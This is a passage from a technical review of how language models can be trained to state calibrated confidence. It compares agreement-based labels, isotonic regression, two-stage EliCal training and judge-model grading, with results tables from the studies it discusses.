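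Meyer and colleagues compared the answers as normalised text, which probably explains some of the weak result. Sonnet's agreement scores had an ECE of 0.144 even though 92% of its answers were right. Overconfidence can account for at most 0.08 of that, because scores of 100% on every answer would have been only eight points too high on average. The rest must come from right answers whose agreement scores were too low, and a likely cause is that the matching counted different wordings of the same answer as different answers.

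Repeated mistakes caused a larger gap between agreement and accuracy in Steyvers and colleagues' data. On the original MMLU-Pro questions, average agreement among GPT-4.1-mini's sampled answers was around 83%, but its most common answer was right on only 54% of the questions.

### How well agreement tracks accuracy

Lyu, Shridhar and colleagues (2025) tested three measures of agreement in *Calibrating Large Language Models with Sample Consistency*, using nine datasets of reasoning problems and models including Llama, Mistral and GPT-4. On average, all three measures were better calibrated than token probabilities or the confidence the models stated when asked. Calibration was better for larger models, and for large models that explained their reasoning before answering.

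Steyvers and colleagues' scores for three models show a similar pattern in ranking. Each cell gives the AUROC of ten-sample agreement, then its ECE, on the datasets before the team removed any questions.

| Model | MMLU-Pro | GSM8K | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.75 / 0.29 | 0.86 / 0.27 | 0.81 / 0.08 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.81 / 0.16 | 0.87 / 0.21 | 0.82 / 0.04 |
| Qwen3 VL 30B | 0.75 / 0.25 | 0.82 / 0.26 | 0.87 / 0.11 |

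Agreement ranks answers well in every case tested, but its calibration varies too much to trust on a new dataset. The poor calibration on GSM8K may be due to the format, because the models had to answer mathematics problems with only an integer and got just 35% to 52% right.

Zollo and colleagues tested how well agreement between sampled answers works without an answer key. They first released the work in April 2026 as *Unsupervised Confidence Calibration for Reasoning LLMs from a Single Generation*. In the current version, they draw only two responses per question and record 1 if the final answers match and 0 if they don't. The noise in these labels averages out over many similar questions, as it does with right-or-wrong labels.

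They trained a logistic regression on 200 questions to predict these matches from the model's internal activations at the end of the first response. They then used 200 other questions to adjust the predictions to match the observed rate of agreement. This takes 800 responses in total, after which a single response is enough to produce a confidence score. They tested the method on 36 combinations of nine reasoning models and five datasets. Here "QA" means questions about science and general knowledge.

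| Source of confidence | ECE, all | ECE, mathematics | ECE, QA | AUROC, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, no training | 0.268 | 0.135 | 0.401 | 0.635 |
| Token probabilities | 0.197 | 0.102 | 0.293 | 0.655 |
| Predictor trained on agreement | 0.083 | 0.046 | 0.119 | 0.685 |
| Predictor trained on correctness | 0.051 | 0.038 | 0.064 | 0.732 |
| Agreement over 100 samples | 0.090 | 0.037 | 0.144 | 0.836 |

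In mathematics, training on agreement worked almost as well as training on correctness, but on QA its calibration error was nearly twice as large. A plausible reason is that mistakes in a calculation tend to produce a different wrong number each time, while a false belief about a fact produces the same wrong answer.

A simple inequality separates the two sources of error:

calibration error against truth ≤ calibration error against agreement + average gap between agreement and truth

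The gap in the last term is the difference between average agreement and average accuracy among answers with the same confidence. Zollo and colleagues prove that the first term on the right goes to zero as the number of unlabelled questions grows, even with only two responses per question, but more questions don't guarantee a smaller gap. The last row of the table gives an idea of the gap's size, because agreement estimated from 100 samples is almost exact and the error on QA is still 0.144.

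The predictor was also fairly robust to unfamiliar questions. When its training and test questions came from different QA datasets, its ECE was 0.157, compared with 0.290 for token probabilities.

These results are for a small separate predictor, with the language model unchanged, so they don't show that a language model can learn to state its confidence equally well. Xi and colleagues' experiment is more direct evidence, since Qwen3-14B learned to state its confidence about as well from agreement as from sampled accuracy.

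## Agreement converted to accuracy on held-out questions

Agreement usually ranks a model's answers well, but it is often far too high to use as a probability. To correct this, a researcher can use questions with known answers to measure how often answers with a given level of agreement are right, then use that accuracy as the confidence label. Hager, Mueller and colleagues (2025) developed this into a full training method in *Uncertainty Distillation*. An earlier workshop paper, *Learning to Generate Verbalized Confidences*, tested the idea on one question-answering task with a smaller model.

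### From frequency to accuracy

The method needs held-out questions, meaning questions that the model has not trained on, and an answer key for them. For the two largest models in the study, Llama 3.2 3B and Ministral 8B, it has five steps:

1. Sample 100 responses to each of 20,000 questions and merge answers that mean the same. (The questions were multiple choice, so this mostly meant extracting the chosen option.)
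2. Record each distinct answer's frequency, which is its share of the 100 samples, and whether it matches the answer key.
3. Fit an isotonic regression to these pairs, which gives an estimated accuracy for every frequency.
4. Replace the accuracy with one of five phrases. "Very low confidence" covers 0% to 20%, "low confidence" covers 20% to 40%, and so on up to "very high confidence".
5. Fine-tune the model to give the answer followed by the phrase.

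Isotonic regression finds the non-decreasing step function that best fits the outcomes. Where accuracy falls as frequency rises, it merges the neighbouring levels and gives them their combined accuracy. The counts in this example are invented. A value on the boundary between two bins goes into the higher one.

| Frequency | Answers | Right | Accuracy | After regression | Label without regression | Label with regression |
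|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 200 | 10 | 5% | 5% | very low | very low |
| 0.3 | 100 | 30 | 30% | 28% | low | low |
| 0.6 | 100 | 26 | 26% | 28% | high | low |
| 0.8 | 100 | 55 | 55% | 55% | very high | medium |
| 1.0 | 100 | 85 | 85% | 85% | very high | very high |

Answers with a frequency of 0.8 are right only 55% of the time, so their label drops from "very high" to "medium". Accuracy is slightly lower at 0.6 than at 0.3, so the regression assigns both frequencies an accuracy of 28%.

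A common alternative is Platt scaling, which fits a two-parameter S-shaped curve. *Pinocchio* (2026) points out that isotonic regression assumes no particular shape, so it can correct errors that an S-shaped curve can't. It needs more data, but 20,000 questions should be plenty.

The converted labels are right only on average over all answers with the same frequency. With the counts above, Sydney (0.6) and Canberra (0.3) would both get "low", although only Canberra is correct. If every answer were Sydney, the label would be "very high", the same as when every answer is correct. The method is a form of group accuracy that groups answers by frequency, and like other group labels, its labels can't distinguish between answers in the same group.

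The regression also treats two kinds of low-frequency answer alike. An answer with a frequency of 0.3 may be the most common of many answers, or it may be second to one with a frequency of 0.7. At the same frequency, a most common answer is probably right more often than a second-place one. Greedy decoding usually produces the most common answer, so the labels may be somewhat too low for the uncertain answers that users see.

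### Results on multiple-choice questions

Hager and colleagues tested the method on MMLU and on SocialIQA, a set of questions about social situations. The table gives AUROC, which the team calculated after sorting every method's scores into five bins.

| Source of confidence | Llama, MMLU | Llama, SocialIQA | Ministral, MMLU | Ministral, SocialIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence after training | 0.743 | 0.784 | 0.693 | 0.632 |
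| Stated confidence before training | 0.548 | 0.545 | 0.587 | 0.539 |
| Token probabilities with isotonic regression | 0.644 | 0.531 | 0.627 | 0.600 |
| Predictor trained on internal activations | 0.669 | 0.595 | 0.555 | 0.587 |
| Model's probability that its answer is true | 0.550 | 0.505 | 0.471 | 0.491 |
| Agreement among 20 new samples | 0.646 | 0.601 | 0.667 | 0.603 |

The trained models performed best in all four settings, with margins of 0.07 and 0.18 for Llama but less than 0.03 for Ministral. They needed one response per question, compared with 20 for the agreement method.

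The comparison is somewhat unfair to agreement, because its scores went into equal-width bins without regression. All scores above 0.8 would count as ties, and a model that usually gives the same answer has many such scores. On MMLU, which has four options per question, the most common answer always has at least 25% of the samples, so the lowest bin would stay empty. Finer bins would probably have given agreement a higher AUROC.

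Before training, Llama's stated confidence was close to useless as a guide to accuracy. On SocialIQA, its answers were right 68.4% of the time at the lowest confidence and 65.1% at the highest. After training, accuracy rose with confidence and was mostly near the range that each phrase stood for. Hager and colleagues show this in plots but do not report expected calibration error (ECE), because a phrase has no exact numerical value.

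Training also lowered accuracy in all four settings, by between 0.9 and 8.1 percentage points, compared with the same models answering the same prompt before training. The largest drop was for Llama on MMLU, from 61.3% to 53.2%. Hager and colleagues describe the loss as small, which is fair for the other three settings but understates this drop.

### What the regression step adds

To test the regression, the team trained Llama on SocialIQA a second time, with labels taken directly from the frequencies. AUROC was 0.680 without the regression and 0.784 with it.

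This is a surprisingly large effect, because the regression is meant to improve calibration and AUROC measures only ranking. A map that never decreases can't place a less frequent answer above a more frequent one. Platt scaling with a positive slope leaves the ranking unchanged, and *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) found a positive slope in all 22 combinations of model and task it tried. Isotonic regression can merge levels into ties, as it did with 0.3 and 0.6 above, but this seldom changes AUROC much.

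The gain must therefore come from how the answers fall into the five bins and from what the model then learns. The first effect is visible in the invented counts, where labels taken directly from the frequencies have an AUROC of 0.818 and labels taken after the regression have one of 0.839. Nearly all of the improvement comes from separating the answers at 0.8 from those at 1.0, which had shared the phrase "very high". The effect would be larger if more of the answers fell into the top bin.

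Crowding also affects training. If most labels are "very high", a model that decodes greedily may write "very high" after almost everything, much as Gemma did in Cacioli's filtered run. The regression lowers many of the labels, which spreads them over more phrases and gives the model more to learn. Some of the gap between 0.680 and 0.784 may also be chance variation between training runs, since the paper reports a single figure for each version.

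If crowding is the main cause, a researcher could improve the ranking without an answer key by setting the bin edges so that each phrase covers the same number of answers. The phrases would no longer correspond to known accuracies, but they would still distinguish answers the model almost always gives from those it usually gives. Training Llama on such labels would be an easy way to test whether the ranking improves.

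Crowding would also explain why Steyvers and colleagues saw no gain in ranking when they corrected agreement scores with an answer key. Their models stated confidence as a number instead of choosing among five phrases, so fewer different scores would have shared a label before the correction.

If calibration is the only goal, applying the regression to a model's existing stated confidence may be enough, without fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues did this for three models on seven datasets, and ECE fell in 19 of the 21 cases, often by a factor of ten or more. In the other two, it was already below 0.02. But the regression can't add information that the stated confidence lacks. Llama's original confidence had an AUROC of about 0.55, so the regression would have turned it into a well-calibrated number close to the model's average accuracy for nearly every answer.

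### Why the questions must be new to the model

Training on a question makes its reference answer more likely. If the regression then uses that question, a high frequency may only mean that the model remembers the answer. Answers at a frequency of 0.8 might be right 95% of the time on questions from the training data but 55% on new ones. A regression fitted to the training questions would label such answers "very high", and the fine-tuned model would be overconfident on new questions.

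To see how much this matters, Hager and colleagues compared two versions of T5, an older and smaller language model, on 15 question-answering tasks. FLAN-T5 had already been trained on these tasks, including some of the questions used for the labels. The team trained the other version, Instruct-T5, on 879 tasks that did not include these 15. They also tested T5-base on SQuAD, where the answers come from a passage of text, after training it on 60,000 SQuAD questions and keeping the rest for the regression. The table gives AUROC.

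| Model | Had seen the questions | Token probabilities | Trained, with regression | Trained, no regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct-T5 | No | 0.667 | 0.751 | 0.751 |
| T5-base | No | 0.771 | 0.804 | 0.800 |
| FLAN-T5 | Yes | 0.892 | 0.873 | 0.883 |

The method performed better than token probabilities for both models that had not seen the questions, but worse for FLAN-T5. The regression step made almost no difference for Instruct-T5 and T5-base, whose frequencies already matched their accuracy well. For FLAN-T5, it slightly reduced AUROC.

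These results are only weak evidence that labels become distorted when the model has already seen the questions. The token probabilities went through their own isotonic regression on the same questions, so familiarity should have distorted both methods. FLAN-T5's stated confidence was also the best of the three in absolute terms. Stated confidence lost its lead over token probabilities mainly because token probabilities did much better for FLAN-T5 than for Instruct-T5, probably because FLAN-T5 had trained on these examples, as Hager and colleagues suggest. AUROC also would not reveal the expected error, since labels that are all too high can still rank answers correctly.

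The argument for using held-out questions is strong even without this experiment, but it is hard to confirm that a model hasn't seen a question, because developers rarely publish their full training data. MMLU and SocialIQA were both several years old when Llama 3.2 and Ministral came out, so either model may have seen the questions used to build its labels. Questions written after a model's training data ends would be safer.

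The held-out questions also need to resemble those the model will face later. Agreement overstates accuracy much more on some datasets than on others, so a regression fitted to one dataset may give poor labels for another. Hager and colleagues tested their models only on the datasets that supplied the labels.

### Training on wrong answers

Each distinct answer becomes at most one training example, however often the model gave it. If 900 of 1,000 samples are right and the other 100 share one mistake, they yield one right answer with a high label and one wrong answer with a low label. The method always keeps the right answer, and the researcher decides how many wrong ones to add.

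Wrong answers in the training data teach the model when to state low confidence, but the loss also covers the answers themselves, so the model learns to produce wrong answers too. If a question appears with one right and three wrong answers, the loss on that question is lowest when the model assigns the right answer a probability of 25%, even if it originally gave that answer 90% of the time.

| Wrong answers per question | Instruct-T5 AUROC | Instruct-T5 accuracy | FLAN-T5 AUROC | FLAN-T5 accuracy |
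|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.723 | 0.529 | 0.868 | 0.609 |
| 1 | 0.737 | 0.486 | 0.876 | 0.620 |
| 2 | 0.751 | 0.449 | 0.873 | 0.614 |
| 3 | 0.757 | 0.447 | 0.883 | 0.611 |

For Instruct-T5, three wrong answers per question raised AUROC by 0.034 and lowered accuracy by 8.2 points. Accuracy was still above the 0.387 measured before training, because the right answers in the data taught the model the tasks. T5-base had already learned its task and had less to gain. In the first version of the paper, Hager and colleagues report that T5-base's accuracy fell from 0.811 to 0.791 after training on right answers alone, and to 0.711 with two wrong answers per question. Adding those wrong answers raised AUROC from 0.707 to 0.805. FLAN-T5 barely changed, perhaps because its earlier training on the tasks made its answers harder to shift.

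The rise in AUROC may exaggerate the benefit. A model that has learned to write "Melbourne (very low confidence)" makes a new mistake and flags it correctly, which raises AUROC without improving its confidence in any answer it would have given before. T5-base's results give some support to this, since 85.2% of its answers with high or very high confidence were right, slightly below the 86.5% for the original model with token probabilities.

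Hager and colleagues' method avoids the collapse that Cacioli's filter caused, even with no wrong answers in the data. It keeps a right answer even if that answer appeared in only a few of the samples, so the data still include low labels. Hager and colleagues recommend adding few wrong answers and used at most one per question for Llama and Ministral. Jang and colleagues' loss, which covers only the confidence tokens, would avoid the trade-off.

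### How many bins and how many samples

Using five bins loses little precision. If accuracies are spread evenly within a bin of width w, replacing each accuracy with the bin's midpoint adds an average squared error of w²/12. For five bins, each 20 points wide, this is 0.0033, far less than the errors from other sources in these experiments. Ten bins would reduce it to 0.0008.

The loss of detail matters more at the top of the scale. "Very high confidence" covers both 81% and 99%, though answers that are 81% accurate contain 19 times as many mistakes as answers that are 99% accurate. That difference may be the most important one for someone deciding which answers to use without checking. Narrower bins near 100% would help, and so would bins holding equal numbers of answers if many answers have high accuracies. Jang and colleagues used eleven evenly spaced levels, which separate 80%, 90% and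 100%.

More levels also leave fewer training examples for each, and a fine-tuned model may never use a level that was rare in its labels. Five levels is a common compromise. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) measures how much ten sampled answers differ in meaning and maps the result to one of five levels. Each level has a set of prewritten sentences that express that degree of doubt, and the model trains on those instead of a fixed phrase.

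The number of samples affects converted labels differently from raw agreement. With ten samples, an answer whose true frequency is 0.6 will sometimes appear eight times. The regression accounts for this because it measures the accuracy of all answers that appeared eight times, including those with a lower true frequency. The labels therefore stay right on average even with few samples, as long as the regression and the labels use the same number of samples. But noise mixes answers with different true frequencies, which makes the labels worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

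Hager and colleagues found that AUROC on SQuAD was clearly lower with very few samples per question and levelled off as the number grew. They used 1,000 samples per question for Instruct-T5 and FLAN-T5 but 100 for Llama and Ministral. With 100 samples, the standard error of a frequency is small compared with bins 0.2 wide, so going from 100 to 1,000 should make little difference.

Sampling uses most of the compute. Drawing 100 samples for each of 20,000 questions produces two million responses per model for each dataset. Sampling for SocialIQA took 350 hours of GPU time, while fine-tuning either of the larger models took three hours on two GPUs.

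## Many agreement labels followed by a few correctness labels

A regression that predicts accuracy from agreement can't distinguish facts a model repeats from mistakes it repeats just as consistently. In *Annotation-Efficient Honesty Alignment via Confidence Elicitation and Calibration*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2026) instead train a model on agreement for a very large number of questions, then continue training it on sampled accuracy for a small number with known answers. They call the method EliCal, short for Elicitation-Then-Calibration, and first described it in *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025).

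### The two stages

The language model's own weights stay fixed. Training adjusts only small matrices added to each linear layer and an output head, which turns the model's activations at the last token of the question into a single number. The loss is the squared difference between that number and the label. Only the labels and the questions change between stages:

1. In stage one, the model gives a greedy answer and 20 sampled answers at temperature 1 to each of 567,647 questions. The label is the share of the samples that mean the same as the greedy answer.
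2. In stage two, training continues from the stage-one weights on as few as 1,000 questions. The label is now the share of the 20 samples that match the answer key. (Ni and colleagues call these correctness annotations.)

For the question about Australia's capital, the stage-one label would be 0.6, because the greedy answer is Sydney. The stage-two label would be 0.3. But this question would probably not be among the thousand, so the model would have to learn the correction from similar questions.

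EliCal's head produces its number before the model writes any of its answer. EliCal therefore doesn't train stated confidence, and we can only infer that its results apply to confidence expressed in words. That inference has some support, because Xi and colleagues found that Qwen3-14B learned to state its confidence about as well from agreement as from sampled accuracy. But a model that states its confidence after answering can also use the answer, which isn't available to EliCal's head.

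### HonestyBench

Ni and colleagues built HonestyBench for these experiments from ten public sets of factual questions that take free-form answers. Natural Questions, TriviaQA, HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and ParaRel supply the training questions and the 37,904 in-domain test questions. SQuAD, WebQuestions, ComplexWebQuestions, MuSiQue and PopQA are used only for testing and supply the 32,805 out-of-domain questions.

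The collection includes answers from three models, Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen2.5 14B and Llama 3 8B, with one greedy and twenty sampled answers per question. A larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, graded every answer against the answer key and labeled whether each sample meant the same as the greedy answer. It also graded the test answers, so its consistent mistakes would not show up in the scores.

The sets differ a lot in size. 2WikiMultihopQA, whose questions need facts from more than one Wikipedia article, and ParaRel, whose questions come from templates, together supply 53% of the training questions. The published averages weight each test set by its number of questions, so 2WikiMultihopQA alone makes up a third of the in-domain average.

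### What each stage contributes

The table gives AUROC for Qwen2.5 7B, multiplied by 100. The second column uses the agreement scores directly as confidence, which takes 20 extra samples for each test question, while the trained models need none.

| Test questions | Agreement itself | Trained on agreement | Trained on 1,000 correctness labels | Both stages | Trained on 560,000 correctness labels |
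|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 80.68 | 77.86 | 72.19 | 82.38 | 84.89 |
| TriviaQA | 90.20 | 86.23 | 68.75 | 87.51 | 88.96 |
| HotpotQA | 80.12 | 77.27 | 74.34 | 84.48 | 85.64 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 55.40 | 54.36 | 76.17 | 82.05 | 83.97 |
| ParaRel | 62.93 | 62.05 | 78.61 | 84.31 | 88.07 |
| In-domain average | 73.62 | 71.19 | 73.41 | 84.36 | 86.20 |
| Out-of-domain average | 70.20 | 69.66 | 77.32 | 84.47 | 85.75 |

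Training on only the agreement labels or only the few correctness labels gives an in-domain average in the low seventies. Training on both gives 84.36, less than two points below training on all 560,000 correctness labels.

The agreement stage contributes most where agreement is already a good guide to correctness, and the correctness stage contributes most where it isn't. Adding the 1,000 correctness labels to the agreement-trained model raised AUROC by 28 points on 2WikiMultihopQA and 22 on ParaRel, but by only 1 on TriviaQA. About 70% of the rise in the average comes from 2WikiMultihopQA. Putting the agreement stage before the 1,000 correctness labels helped most on TriviaQA, where the gain was 19 points, compared with about 6 on 2WikiMultihopQA and ParaRel.

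The comparison probably exaggerates the value of stage one, because the model trained on 1,000 correctness labels alone looks undertrained. Its output head started untrained, and each update used at least 128 questions, so a pass over the 1,000 questions gave at most eight updates. Its average in-domain ECE was 0.15, worse than the roughly 0.11 it would have had if it gave every question a confidence of 43%, the average accuracy. Stage one provides thousands of updates, so some of its benefit may come from starting stage two with a trained head. That would help explain why stage one added 6 points on 2WikiMultihopQA, where agreement was almost useless. A first stage on an unrelated target would have tested this, but Ni and colleagues didn't run one. However, a trained head can't easily explain why the gain was three times as large on TriviaQA, so the agreement labels themselves must matter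 too.

Other models gained less. Running stage one before training on the 1,000 correctness labels raised the in-domain average from 74.50 to 83.30 for Qwen2.5 14B, from 79.31 to 84.39 for Qwen2.5 32B, and from 74.86 to 79.54 for Llama 3 8B. On 2WikiMultihopQA, Llama scored slightly lower with stage one than without it (74.80 versus 77.12).

Llama's results also show that a prediction made before answering can miss information that sampling captures. On Natural Questions, TriviaQA and HotpotQA, agreement over 20 fresh samples beat both the two-stage model and the model trained on all the correctness labels. Agreement may still be the better score when the questions resemble trivia and there is enough compute to draw 20 samples for each.

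### Repairing a systematic error

On 2WikiMultihopQA, agreement had an AUROC of 55.40, barely above guessing, and an ECE of 0.28. The model trained on agreement had similar scores, with an AUROC of 54.36 and an ECE of 0.24. After stage two, its AUROC was 82.05 and its ECE was 0.05. Using a regression to convert agreement to accuracy could have fixed the ECE but not the AUROC. Stage two fixed both because the model learns from the question as well as from how often it repeats an answer.

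Ni and colleagues don't explain why agreement fails on this set. One plausible cause is that the model repeats a default answer. A model asked for the nationality of an obscure film's director might say "American" nearly every time without knowing anything about the film.

The way the samples were compared may also be partly responsible. Word overlap between the greedy answer and the same 20 samples gave an AUROC of 67.82, much better than the 55.40 from comparing meanings. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model showed a similar difference, but for Llama, comparing meanings worked slightly better. Asking Qwen2.5 7B for its confidence, with ten examples in the prompt and no training, gave an AUROC of 73.24, so the model evidently had useful information that agreement missed.

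Very few labels were enough for the repair. Ni and colleagues drew the 1,000 questions at random, so only about 295 would have come from 2WikiMultihopQA and 236 from ParaRel. A model can learn from 295 labels which kinds of question it tends to get wrong, but not which individual facts it has wrong.

Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, argue that many predictors of correctness rely on shortcuts in the question. A predictor may use the model's weakness on a topic, or the ease of guessing between two options, without detecting whether the model has learned the particular answer. Two of their examples involve datasets in HonestyBench's training data, ParaRel and HotpotQA. Llama 3 8B's accuracy on ParaRel leans heavily towards 0 or 1 depending on the domain, and HotpotQA includes questions with only two possible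 answers.

If this is what stage two teaches, its effect is similar to that of a group-accuracy label, with groups that the model finds itself. The stated confidence would also be too high when the model makes an unusual mistake on a kind of question it normally gets right.

The improvement in calibration was not limited to one set. These are the average ECEs for Qwen2.5 7B:

| Source of confidence | In-domain | Out-of-domain |
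|---|---|---|
| Agreement itself | 0.16 | 0.27 |
| Trained on agreement | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Trained on 1,000 correctness labels | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Both stages | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Thermometer | 0.06 | 0.07 |

Thermometer, an existing method, rescales the model's probability that its answer is right, using a different temperature for each task. It nearly matches EliCal's ECE, but its in-domain AUROC is only 59.48. Ni and colleagues found that its temperatures were mostly high, which lowered confidence on all questions to near the average accuracy.

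### Two samples instead of twenty

Ni and colleagues repeated stage one with fewer samples per question. Each cell gives two average AUROCs for Qwen2.5 7B, first on the in-domain tests and then on the out-of-domain tests.

| Samples per question | Agreement itself | Trained on agreement | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 68.04 / 65.58 | 70.70 / 69.90 | 84.41 / 84.80 |
| 5 | 71.44 / 68.29 | 71.54 / 71.88 | 84.52 / 84.74 |
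| 10 | 72.78 / 69.54 | 71.36 / 70.71 | 84.51 / 84.68 |
| 20 | 73.62 / 70.20 | 71.19 / 69.66 | 84.36 / 84.47 |

Cutting the samples from 20 to 2 lowers agreement's in-domain AUROC by more than five points, because each score becomes much noisier. For an answer that the model repeats 60% of the time, the standard error rises from 0.11 to 0.35, and the score can only be 0, 0.5 or 1. Yet a model trained on these labels does almost as well as one trained on 20-sample labels, and better than the two-sample labels it learned from (70.70 versus 68.04). The noise is random, so it averages out over the many questions that the model treats alike. After stage two, the difference between training on 2 and 20 samples disappears.

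Drawing more samples does not correct a systematic error. On 2WikiMultihopQA, going from 2 samples to 20 raised the AUROC of agreement from 51.13 to 55.40, and the AUROC of the model trained on agreement from 52.48 to 54.36. Training on a thousand correctness labels then raised the model's AUROC by 28 points.

Two samples per question are enough when the set of questions is large. When Zollo and colleagues trained their small predictor on only 200 questions, using five responses per question instead of two raised AUROC from 0.685 to 0.708, though ECE hardly changed.

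Two samples might be too few for training a model to write its confidence. Suppose the model repeats its greedy answer 80% of the time on a certain kind of question. With two samples, the label is 100% for 64% of these questions, 50% for 32% and 0% for the rest. The average is still 80%, and EliCal's head, trained on squared error, would learn to predict that average. But a model trained with cross-entropy and decoded greedily would write "100%". With 20 samples, the most common label is 80%, so the extra samples would help.

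### Unfamiliar questions

In the out-of-domain tests, the two-stage model scored 84.47, about the same as its in-domain score. These tests are fairly mild because the questions have the same free-form format as the training questions, and most also come from Wikipedia.

MMLU is a harder test because its questions are multiple choice. Ni and colleagues found that a model trained only on correctness did worse than EliCal on MMLU, even with all 560,000 correctness labels. In-domain, by contrast, stage one added little with that many labels (86.49 with it and 86.20 without). EliCal also did consistently better on MMLU when the researchers turned confidence into a yes-or-no prediction of whether the answer was right.

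Their explanation is that agreement labels teach the model to use internal signals, while correctness labels alone teach it facts about particular tasks. The shortcuts that Seo and colleagues describe fit this explanation well, since knowing which ParaRel templates are hard helps on new ParaRel questions but not on a multiple-choice law exam.

*Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) reports a similar pattern for linear classifiers trained on a model's activations. Some were trained to predict semantic entropy, which measures how much sampled answers vary in meaning, and others to predict correctness. On unseen tasks, the semantic entropy classifiers detected wrong answers better, even though they were trained without an answer key. The classifiers also predicted semantic entropy more accurately than correctness, which suggests that semantic entropy is easier to read from the activations.

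*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports the opposite. Its classifiers could separate right answers from wrong ones when trained on correctness, but not when trained on semantic entropy. Repeated misconceptions can explain much of the conflict. The link between entropy and correctness was especially weak on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions.

In EliCal's out-of-domain tests, the model trained only on agreement beat the one trained on 1,000 correctness labels by about five points on WebQuestions and ComplexWebQuestions, nearly tied with it on MuSiQue, and did about 11 points worse on SQuAD and PopQA. What a model learns from agreement seems to carry over to new questions fairly well, but the errors in agreement carry over too. Correctness labels from one subject may not remove errors specific to another, so a researcher moving to a new subject should collect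 some labels there.

### How many correctness labels are enough

Ni and colleagues say that 1,000 correctness labels achieve about 98% of the performance of 560,000. This is the ratio of the two AUROCs, 84.36 and 86.20, and it overstates how close they are because guessing already scores 50. A comparison with agreement training alone is more informative. The 1,000 labels close 88% of the gap between agreement training and full correctness training for Qwen2.5 7B, but only 67% for Llama 3 8B. They didn't test fewer than 1,000 labels, so the experiments don't show where performance starts to fall.

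The number of correctness labels needed probably depends less on the total number of questions than on how many kinds of question the model gets wrong in a consistent way. Each kind needs enough labels to show those errors. A random sample works well if these kinds are common, as they are in HonestyBench, but it could miss rare ones.

A label also takes more work than the word "annotation" suggests, because each of the 1,000 questions has 20 marked answers. Stage two therefore uses 1,000 reference answers and 20,000 marks. When the answers are short and factual and a judge model marks them, most of the work is in obtaining the reference answers. If experts had to mark long answers by hand, marking would be most of the work, although grouping answers with the same meaning would reduce the number of marks needed.

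Marking only one answer per question might work, but the sample-count experiment doesn't test this because it changed only the agreement labels. Noise matters more in stage two because there are far fewer questions to average over. If the 295 questions from 2WikiMultihopQA fell into ten equally common kinds, one mark per question would leave a standard error of about nine points in the measured accuracy for each kind. As with other right-or-wrong labels, marking more answers per question would help only if the model got the same question right on some attempts and wrong on others.

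The count of 1,000 also leaves out the labels used to choose which saved version of each model to keep. Ni and colleagues made that choice on the in-domain test set, which has nearly 38,000 marked questions, so the in-domain scores of all the trained models are slightly too high. Anyone using the method on a new subject would need extra marked questions for this step, though a few hundred would probably be enough.

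This method needs fewer answer keys, but stage one still takes a lot of computation. Each model generates twenty samples and a greedy answer for every training question, a total of 11.9 million responses, and the 32-billion-parameter judge then makes 11.4 million comparisons. Taking two samples per question instead of twenty would reduce the responses to 1.7 million. Using fewer questions might save more computation, since adding stage-one questions helped less as their number grew. If every question already has an answer key, as in HonestyBench, marking the samples for correctness takes about as much computation as comparing them with each other. In that case, a researcher might as well train on correctness throughout, unless the model will be given questions in unfamiliar formats such as MMLU's.

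## Correctness graded by a judge model

Most of the labels described so far depend on deciding which answers are right. A program can check a multiple-choice letter or a number, but grading an open-ended answer such as "It's Canberra, in the ACT" takes some judgment. People are too slow to grade hundreds of thousands of answers, so researchers usually use a judge model, and its mistakes become part of the confidence labels.

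### Why string matching fails

Exact matching accepts an answer only if it is the same string as a reference answer. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) checked it against human marks on 141 short answers to factual questions. It accepted none of the 26 wrong answers, but it rejected 48 of the 115 right ones. Some of these were paraphrases of a reference answer, and others were answers that the reference list left out.

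A looser rule accepts any answer that contains the reference answer. On the same answers, it rejected only 19 right ones but accepted two wrong ones. *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a question about moving quickly on foot, with the reference answer "run". The rule would accept the reply "a bank run" because it contains that word.

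Marking right answers as wrong can badly distort confidence. Feng and colleagues used exact-match marks to recalibrate the stated confidence of two models and to choose the best correction. On new answers, the chosen corrections improved the Brier score by 0.239 when the answers were marked by exact match, but worsened it by 0.103 when humans marked the same answers. With the corrections, a user who accepted only answers with at least 80% confidence would have discarded 57.4 more right answers per 100 and only 7.8 more wrong ones. In a repeat with 255 new questions, the human-scored Brier score worsened by just 0.017, with a confidence interval that included zero, so the usual size of the effect is unclear.

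### What the judge has to go on

A judge with an answer key reads the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, then decides whether the two answers match. It needs little knowledge of the subject, but it can mark a correct answer wrong if the key is incomplete. Feng and colleagues found 26 answers that a dataset had marked wrong but that annotators judged correct after looking up the facts. Judges given only the reference answers scored these answers 0.29 to 0.34 out of 1 on average, while judges also given retrieved facts scored them 0.65 to 0.78.

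A judge can also mark questions that have no answer key by relying on what it learned in training, but it may make the same mistakes as the model it is marking. If both models give Sydney as the capital of Australia, the label for "Sydney" will be 100%, and it will measure agreement between the two models instead of correctness. Feng and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Chalamalasetti and Vajjala as evidence that judges without a reference answer tend to be too generous.

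FactForm, the judge that Feng and colleagues propose, combines these sources. If an answer matches the key, the judge normally marks it correct. Otherwise it checks the answer against a short note of facts from Wikipedia, and it uses its own knowledge only if the note isn't enough to decide. The Wikipedia searches are based only on the question, so a wrong answer can't bias them towards evidence that supports it. The judge records its decisions on a form with fixed options, and a program turns them into a score. FactForm costs about four times as much per answer as an ordinary judge with a key.

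### A thousand marked answers

Kapoor and colleagues trained versions of Llama 2 and Mistral 7B on labels marking answers as right or wrong, using questions from 16 public datasets. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo grade the open-ended answers. For each one, they gave it the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, which they described as a student's, and told it to reply yes or no. They also told it to ignore small formatting differences but to reject an answer that offered two different alternatives.

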